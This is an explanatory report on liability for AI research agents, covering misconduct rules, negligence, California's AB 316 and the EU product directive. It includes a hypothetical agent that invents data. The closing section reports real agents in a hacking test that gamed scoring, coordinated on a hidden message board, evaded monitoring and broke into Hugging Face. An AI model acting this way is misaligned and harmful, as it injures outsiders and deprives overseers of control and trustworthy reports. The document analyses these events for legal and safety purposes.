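| Had no specific warning, compared a sample of values with the instrument files and missed the invented ones | Honest error |
| Knew the system had invented data before and approved the paper without checking any | Reckless |
| Read in the log that the agent had made up the values and submitted the paper anyway | Knowing |
| Told the agent to fill gaps with invented values and present them as measurements | Intentional |

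The original case falls between the first two rows, because the scientist had only a general awareness of AI errors and checked nothing. Much would then depend on accepted practice, which is still developing. Skipping the comparison between agents' data and the instrument files is a clear departure if most chemistry groups do it, but if few do, the scientist can argue that the group worked as others do.

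During the consultation, several people asked HHS for examples that would separate careless from reckless supervision. HHS reworded the definition in response but gave no examples in its reply. Mondaq's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* suggests that the definition could make supervisors more accountable. A professor who knows that a student's agents have invented data, and lets the student carry on unchecked, could therefore be at risk too. HHS's account of why it updated the rule does mention AI, as a way to detect falsified images.

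If the university finds honest error, the scientist is cleared but the paper is still false. The university may tell the journal that the data look unreliable before it finishes the case, and the journal can retract the paper. Part 93 does not cover the software vendor, which sold the group a licence and received no federal research money itself. The manufacturer's claim for compensation is a separate civil matter.

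### Retractions and invented references

Journals can retract a paper without showing that anyone was reckless. COPE's revised guidelines recommend retracting papers that misrepresent how they came about, including through "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Serious concerns about who is accountable for the research are also grounds for retraction.

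Hiding the use of AI can have different consequences under journal rules and under Part 93. A journal may retract the paper, and ICMJE says nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under Part 93, not disclosing AI use is not misconduct unless it amounts to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It might be falsification if the methods section said that a chemist had inspected every X-ray pattern when an agent had done it.

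Invented references also fit Part 93 poorly, since a reference is not normally data or a result. Many have appeared in conference papers that passed peer review. Emami and colleagues cite a check that confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work.

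Penalties for invented references would be fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. But they would miss citations of real papers that don't support the statement, which may be a more common fault. Lotz and Wenzel report that language models invent fewer references when they can search the literature, but often cite sources that don't support what they say. Even among current models that search the web, roughly 25% to 50% of citations had this fault. A reviewer has to read the source to find such an error, which takes much longer than checking that it exists.

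### How often researchers disclose their use of AI

Few authors report using AI. The blog post *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026) summarises two research letters on papers submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI, though actual use is probably higher, according to the post. At the JAMA journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or polishing language.

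Word patterns also suggest that many authors don't disclose their use of AI. Lotz and Wenzel cite a study of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 that found at least 13% used words typical of AI, such as "delves", unusually often. That is more than twice the highest disclosure rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of papers and some authors may not think that using AI to polish a sentence needs a declaration.

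These numbers do not measure whether disclosure rules change what authors do. Measuring that would require comparing similar journals with and without a rule, or the same journal before and after it introduced one. Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, since disclosure invites extra questions from reviewers and undisclosed use is unlikely to be caught if the text reads well.

Even an honest disclosure may be too vague to be useful. "We used AI to assist with this study" would be true of the polymer paper, but it would not help a reader find the invented measurements. Lotz and Wenzel's statement about their own article is a better model because readers can tell from it which parts a human checked. They say that agents searched the literature, summarised papers and looked for counterarguments, while they themselves wrote the draft and read every work they cited. They also list errors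 they caught, including one-sided assessments and wrong author names.

### What scientists want to check for themselves

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. It groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork. Several said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

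Besides checking that the final answer is accurate, researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unsuitable for science if researchers cannot inspect how the system produced it, or if an agent read confidential data without permission. It proposes testing agents on these points, for example by checking whether a literature agent overlooks contradictory evidence. Scientists would help design the tests, which do not yet exist.

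The 17 interviewees came from a network that Ai2, which develops research agents itself, had built through earlier surveys. The sample is too small to show how common their views are, but the interviews do show what some working scientists would want before putting their names to an agent's work. Several of their demands go beyond the journals' disclosure rules. They also called for training in AI use and for enforced guidelines.

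One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Lotz and Wenzel give a practical reason for doing so: someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. A lead scientist without that experience could sign the polymer paper and accept responsibility for it, but could not carry out the checks needed to justify signing it.

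## Civil liability for negligence and defective products

Disciplining the lead scientist would not cover the manufacturer's losses in branch A or the technician's medical bills in branch B. Each would have to sue for compensation. Carelessness is easier to establish in a civil case than in a misconduct case, because recklessness under Part 93 requires indifference to a *known* risk, whereas a person can be negligent by missing a risk that a careful colleague would have noticed. A court could therefore find the scientist's approval negligent even if the university had cleared the scientist of misconduct.

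Liability rules vary by country and, in the United States, by state. California has had a statute on AI and civil defences since January 2026. In the European Union, member states must apply new rules on defective products from 9 December 2026.

### The steps of a negligence claim

In a California negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the loss is of a kind that courts compensate. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), describes a breach as conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The table applies these requirements to one possible lawsuit in each branch.

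| Step | Branch A: the manufacturer sues the lead scientist | Branch B: the technician sues the software vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Doubtful, because the two never dealt with each other | Likely, because an unsafe protocol can obviously hurt laboratory staff |
| Breach | Did the scientist check the data as carefully as other chemists would? | Did the vendor test whether its agents propose dangerous reactions, and block them? |
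| Causation | The manufacturer could have tested the additive before changing its production line | The scientist approved the protocol and the laboratory chose to run it |
| Loss | Money only | Bodily injury |

How much checking a court expects of each party will depend partly on what that party could see. The polymer group had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues' tests found that faults were easier to detect with access to both, so it would be reasonable to expect more checking from the group than from the journal's reviewers.

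To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was foreseeable. Foreseeability depends largely on how precisely the court describes the harm. The vendor could not have predicted this particular reaction, but any seller of software for writing chemistry protocols can foresee that a protocol might be dangerous. Courts usually consider the general kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, which helps the technician. The Assembly committee still expected autonomous AI to make this step harder, because some of an AI tool's actions will be neither what its owner wanted nor traceable to a human design choice.

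### Employers, staff and software

Injured people usually sue organisations, which have money and insurance. They can often do this through employer liability, which requires an employer to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the lead scientist carelessly approved the protocol, the university would normally be liable, and the vendor would be liable for a careless engineer.

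The rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's fault does not transfer directly to a software agent doing the same work. A court must first find that the employee was at fault, but software has no legal duties to breach, and there may be no careless employee behind its mistake. The technician would have to show that the vendor or the university was itself careless in designing, choosing or supervising the agents.

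Treating agents as employees would also bring in the exception that employers are generally not liable for what staff do outside the scope of their job. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of a "rogue" AI would make that argument. An agent may have only a prompt, without the job description and supervisor that a technician has, so its owner could easily claim afterwards that the harmful step was never part of its task.

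Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline similarly argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including fees. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, so it did not need to apply the rules on employees.

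That reasoning suits a company that uses a chatbot to talk to its own customers. In branch B, however, three organisations handled the protocol before anyone was hurt, and each can say it was someone else's work.

### How workers' compensation changes the technician's claim

In California, as in most of the United States, the injured technician usually cannot sue the cloud laboratory that ran the reaction, because it is the technician's employer. Workers' compensation pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions.

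Workers' compensation works well when agents are involved, because an injured technician gets paid without proving what the agents did or why. But it does not cover pain and suffering, and it replaces only part of the technician's wages. To recover the rest, the technician has to sue someone other than the employer, such as the vendor, the university or the model developer.

The lawsuit therefore excludes the laboratory, even though it controlled the room and could have refused the job. The remaining defendants may never have seen the equipment, and they will argue that the laboratory was mostly to blame. The laboratory's insurer may also try to recover its payments from them.

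### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In branch B, the model developer, the vendor and the university all fall within that description, so none of them could use this defense.

The change is limited. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its *AB 316* analysis (2025), knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, and AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault.

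TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to foreseeability or to another party's fault. The final text addresses this concern by letting defendants keep every other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

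So the vendor may not argue that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen such a protocol, or that the laboratory should have refused to run it. The foreseeability argument comes close to the one the statute bans. The Assembly committee quoted colleagues who expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the enacted version lets defendants present evidence on that point. Courts will have to decide when evidence of unforeseeable behaviour amounts to a forbidden claim of autonomy.

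AB 316's main effect is probably to block arguments about the agent's scope of duty. A university could not escape liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded its instructions and was therefore responsible for its own actions, and would instead have to explain what its own people did.

### Why a false paper is hard to sue over

AB 316 helps the manufacturer in branch A very little, because the manufacturer's main problem is that its loss is purely financial, not that the agents were autonomous. US courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for such losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A single false paper could mislead thousands of companies, and its authors could not estimate or insure against the companies' combined losses.

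The manufacturer might instead try strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves carelessness. But *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* shows why a paper is unlikely to count as a product. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book.

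In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled against the plaintiffs. The judges distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. They feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing theories. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Other courts had already rejected claims by a nursing student who followed a remedy in a textbook and by people injured in an explosion while mixing a chemical from a metalworking manual.

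In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a later case about car repair manuals, the Ninth Circuit rejected a strict liability claim because the claimant had lost only money. The manufacturer has the same difficulty, because strict liability in California would not cover a purely financial loss even if a court accepted that a paper was a product.

European judges reached a similar result in a case about health advice in an Austrian newspaper, *Kronen-Zeitung*. The newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

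EU law has imposed liability without fault for defective products since 1985. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that advice printed in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as only the medium that carried it. Strict liability therefore did not apply to the publisher, the printer or even the columnist, although national law might still allow a claim based on fault.

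Some commentators made a good argument for the other side, which the law firm Knoetzl described before the ruling. They pointed out that people buy newspapers for their contents, not for the paper, and reasoned that if a ready meal with a harmful dose of an ingredient is defective, a recipe with the same dose should be too. The comparison is strongest when readers can follow the instructions without exercising judgement. It is weaker for a research paper, since other scientists expect to test its claims.

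The manufacturer would have a better case if it had dealt with the scientist directly instead of only reading the journal. If it had hired the polymer group as consultants, it could sue for breach of contract, and the group would probably have owed it a duty of care. Moffatt also lost only money, but he succeeded because he was Air Canada's customer. The manufacturer could sue for deceit if the scientist knew that the measurements were invented and wanted the manufacturer to rely on them.

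*Winter* leaves more room for a claim over the protocol in branch B. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that a person uses to do something, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. A file that sets how much reagent a robot adds looks more like the chart than the book.

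### The new EU rules on defective products

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. The old rules still cover earlier products.

An EU directive takes effect through national legislation. Germany's parliament held the first reading of its implementing bill on 4 March 2026, and the law is scheduled to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* (2026).

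The directive's definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud, so the vendor's research agents are products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive goes much further than AB 316 because the technician does not have to show that anyone was careless.

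Several of the vendor's likely arguments would also fail. It could not rely on having warned users to check every protocol, since a warning does not make a defective product safe. It also could not use its licence to exclude liability to the technician. It would struggle to argue that the lead scientist should have read the protocol more carefully, because foreseeable use includes lapses in concentration. Fault by the laboratory would not reduce the vendor's liability to the technician. Only fault by the technician, or by someone for whom the technician is responsible, could reduce it.

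The protocol may itself be a product. The directive covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information needed to make a physical item by controlling machinery automatically. Its examples of such machinery are drills, lathes, mills and 3D printers. A file that directs robots to synthesise a compound seems to fit this description, but no court has yet decided the point.

Branch A is different. The text confirms four separate obstacles to the manufacturer's claim:

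- Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim compensation, and the manufacturer is a company.
- Purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability.
- "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", so the false paper falls outside the rules.
- A defect means a lack of safety, so an agent that is merely bad at chemistry is not defective in this sense.

The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as the cloud laboratory's reactor. The exclusion for data is wider and covers files with any professional use, so a scientist could not claim for corrupted measurements even if they also used the files privately. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of such financial loss with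 the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The term "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The vendor qualifies because it built the agents. The model developer made a component of them, and would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agents unsafe. The technician could then recover the full amount from either company, and the two would divide the cost between themselves.

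The model developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design or from instructions the vendor gave it. The two companies may therefore argue over whether the model was unsafe or the vendor set it up badly. If the model developer is outside the EU, the technician can sue the company that imported the software or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

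A laboratory that writes its own control software can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The technician's claim against their employer would still be subject to national rules on workplace accidents. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance largely replaces such claims. The directive allows an insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights to sue the manufacturer, so the insurer could sue the vendor.

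The university could unintentionally take on a manufacturer's liability. Suppose the vendor sold its agents only for reading papers and planning experiments, and the polymer group connected them to laboratory robots. If the vendor had not foreseen this change and the change created a new hazard, it would probably be a "substantial modification". Anyone who makes such a modification and then puts the product into service is liable as its manufacturer.

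However, the rules cover only products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. The directive treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, but it does not specifically address grant-funded university research. A group that sells contract research would be more clearly covered than one working only on its own questions.

### Evidence, presumptions and defences

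The technician would know very little about how the agents produced the protocol, but the directive allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court for evidence that the defendant holds, which could include the agents' logs. The court can order the vendor to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form the technician can understand. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

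If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the technician shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused the technician's.

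Agents are likely to trigger a further presumption, which applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because the technology is complex. The technician would then need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. They would not have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings made the case hard to prove. The vendor can contest every presumption, for example with test results showing that its agents reject dangerous reactions.

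The vendor might also use the state-of-the-art defence, or development risk defence. The vendor must prove that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, so its own ignorance is not enough. The relevant period continues for as long as the vendor controls the product, which may be years for software it can still update.

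This defence looks weak in branch B. Even if the vendor could not have predicted the exact protocol, it needs to show that nobody could have discovered the defect behind it. The defence fails if ordinary testing would have revealed that the agents sometimes ignore heat build-up. It is more plausible for a hazard unknown to chemistry, such as a compound whose instability nobody had observed.

Member states may restrict the defence for specific types of product in the public interest. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, Hungary does not allow it for medicines that patients use as instructed. The outcome could therefore depend on the country as well as the product.

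The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. If a university group downloads free agents and connects them itself, there may be no manufacturer to hold liable. An injured technician could then have only a negligence claim against the university under national law, whereas the same accident with a commercial vendor's system would have given them a no-fault claim against the vendor.

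### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* describes the directive's main tools as duties to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions of fault.

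ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". Baker McKenzie notes that national law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

The withdrawal matters most for losses the product rules don't cover. In branch A, the manufacturer has to rely on national law, which can vary widely. French courts compensate purely financial loss more readily than German ones. The proposed directive would have helped some claimants prove fault, but it would have left each country to decide which losses to compensate. Under the directive, a German manufacturer that relied on the polymer paper might therefore have lost its claim even with better evidence.

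Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* describes a study, published by Parliament in July 2025, that found both directives inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended a separate system of liability without fault. In December 2025, however, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

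The dispute returned in October 2026, after AI agents had reached the systems of outside organisations during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considered the EU's existing general law on AI, the AI Act, sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted rules that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

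*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, telling Parliament that they had been very reluctant to proceed and that no agreement had been in sight. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had pointed out in an earlier interview that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. His argument is convincing, since a fine on the vendor would not pay the technician anything, but the new product rules already cover many physical injuries. The case for another directive therefore rests mainly on other kinds of harm and on defendants who are not manufacturers.

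### Does agentic research create a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can know what it will do. The maker or operator of a conventional machine usually meets that condition. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in ways that neither of them can predict, even in principle. Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would be unjust, and that society was unlikely to give up such machines.

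By contrast, the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in a 1996 essay that general legal principles could handle most problems of the internet, just as there was no need for a special "law of the horse". The Assembly committee cited the essay and applied its reasoning to AI. It described AI systems as tools that people use, and saw the question in any lawsuit as which people or companies should be responsible.

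*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. They compare low-risk systems with an owner to Pomeranians, and dangerous systems with an owner to pit bulls. They compare an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered to a fox, which is low in risk but hard to control, and a dangerous system with no identifiable owner to a wolf.

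The comparison exposes a weakness in Matthias's argument when it is applied to compensation. A dog owner cannot predict when the dog will bite, but the law can still make the owner pay, because they chose to keep the dog and could have restrained it or bought insurance. Similarly, the vendor in branch B can test its agents, limit them and buy insurance without knowing what they will do next.

Most research pipelines also have identifiable owners, because somebody applied for the grant, signed the licence and paid for the laboratory order. Wolves are harder to trace to an owner. Farrar cites the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and suggests that regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable if such a system caused widespread damage after its creators had lost control. But those agents had a known developer, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the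 attack was foreseeable. A self-sustaining network of agents that nobody owned would be a much better example of a wolf.

The rules on financial loss and published information, rather than Matthias's argument, explain why the manufacturer in the polymer project goes uncompensated. The manufacturer would have almost the same difficulty if human chemists had written the false paper without any AI. Courts created these rules long before research agents existed, partly to protect the exchange of ideas, though agents may make the consequences worse by producing far more papers.

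Matthias is more persuasive about blame. The technician can get money through workers' compensation or the EU directive without establishing that anyone did wrong, but there may still be nobody who can explain why the accident happened. Weinstock points out that an agent may divide a task among thousands of other agents, and no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

The same problem can defeat a negligence claim in California. The vendor tested its agents on ordinary reactions, the scientist relied on those tests, and the model developer did not know that anyone was using its model for chemistry. A court might find that each acted reasonably given what they knew, even though their combined system was unsafe. The technician would then receive only workers' compensation. Under the EU directive, a claim against the vendor would not depend on what the vendor knew. California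 courts could reach a similar result by treating the agents as products, a possibility that the Assembly committee left open.

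## Two research runs that reached outside systems in July 2026

The polymer project is invented, but in July 2026 AI agents in two real tests acted against people and companies that had no part in the research. OpenAI ran the first test on its own models and now faces a lawsuit from California. A UK government institute ran the second on a model made by Anthropic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

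OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its agents worked through ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says that 198 of the exercises have not been solved by any model. Some of these are impossible because the specified weakness cannot be exploited. Agents stuck on those exercises began looking for ways to cheat.

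OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

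The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret data without doing the exercises. But they expected the scoring program to read their logs and reject an improperly obtained answer, a check OpenAI had never set up, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into an account on another service and systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

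OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no halt to the work |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
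| 5 July | An outage leads staff to find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and restarts the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who did it | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks the next day whether its own data are safe |
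| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | The two companies compare notes and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. On 27 June the decision to carry on was left to whoever was on call. OpenAI is now also writing rules on who may pause a test and who must tell affected outsiders.

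### What the investigations left out

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning and found that many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, but neither this recognition nor the hesitation stopped many of them. One agent refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. A research group that expects its agents to report each other's misconduct would therefore have to give them a way to do so and test whether they use it.

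The human decisions are much harder to reconstruct. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they marked, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

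The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own report to learn what its staff knew and decided. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, complains that the report quotes essentially no reasoning from either the models or the employees. A reader commenting there on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US plane crash. That comparison is useful for assigning responsibility because crash investigators examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages, which may be one of the more useful effects of California's lawsuit.

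### From a letter to a lawsuit

The first formal response came on 3 August, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and staff concerns about safeguards, and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it had the tests under control.

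California was not among the 15, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September, and his office served a subpoena on the 30th. Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

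On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. The state makes two claims:

- *Unfair competition.* California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety while training and testing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack outsiders.
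- *Public nuisance.* A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, as a polluted river does. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the alleged danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

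According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures are hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, because an agent that gets around a minor restriction inside a test and one that hacks another company might both count as a loss of control. The state would have a strong case for deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete count, and a weaker one if OpenAI had never given a total and the other incidents affected nobody outside the company.

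OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Pointing to a challenge shared by other labs may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also make it harder for the company to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

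In early December the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were untested.

### Why the state did not sue for negligence

A state can sue an AI company for negligence. Florida did so over ChatGPT in June 2026, and also claimed strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint, the state's Attorney General relies on authority to bring common-law claims in the public interest.

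A negligence claim fits California's case less well. It requires an injury to the claimant, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than the state's. It also mainly compensates for past losses, whereas Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models.

The Unfair Competition Law avoids both difficulties. The attorney general can enforce it without showing that anyone lost money, and a court can order a company to change its behaviour. A deception claim requires only that statements were likely to mislead the public. The state could therefore win a claim over what OpenAI said about its safeguards without proving that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in. California Attorney General Bonta's office has used the same law against Hyundai and Kia, in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*.

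The penalties could be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could argue for far more violations, for example by counting every misleading statement to a customer. Profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the hacking. The court orders therefore probably matter more than the money.

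Public nuisance is the riskier claim. It lets the state act against a danger before the worst has happened, but the state must identify a right that the public shares, and a break-in at one private company does not obviously interfere with one. Courts have also disagreed about how far the claim applies beyond land and pollution. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory in a case about opioid marketing. Knowledge of the danger was central to the California case, which may explain why Bonta stresses that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product".

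### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face suffered the break-in, so it could sue for its own losses, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers.

Negligence looks like Hugging Face's most natural claim. The warnings of May, June and early July would help it show that OpenAI should have foreseen an escape, and AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents had acted autonomously. But OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's losses were purely financial and so barred by the same rule that defeats the polymer manufacturer. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had interfered with its property. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because flaws in Hugging Face's own software contributed to the break-in.

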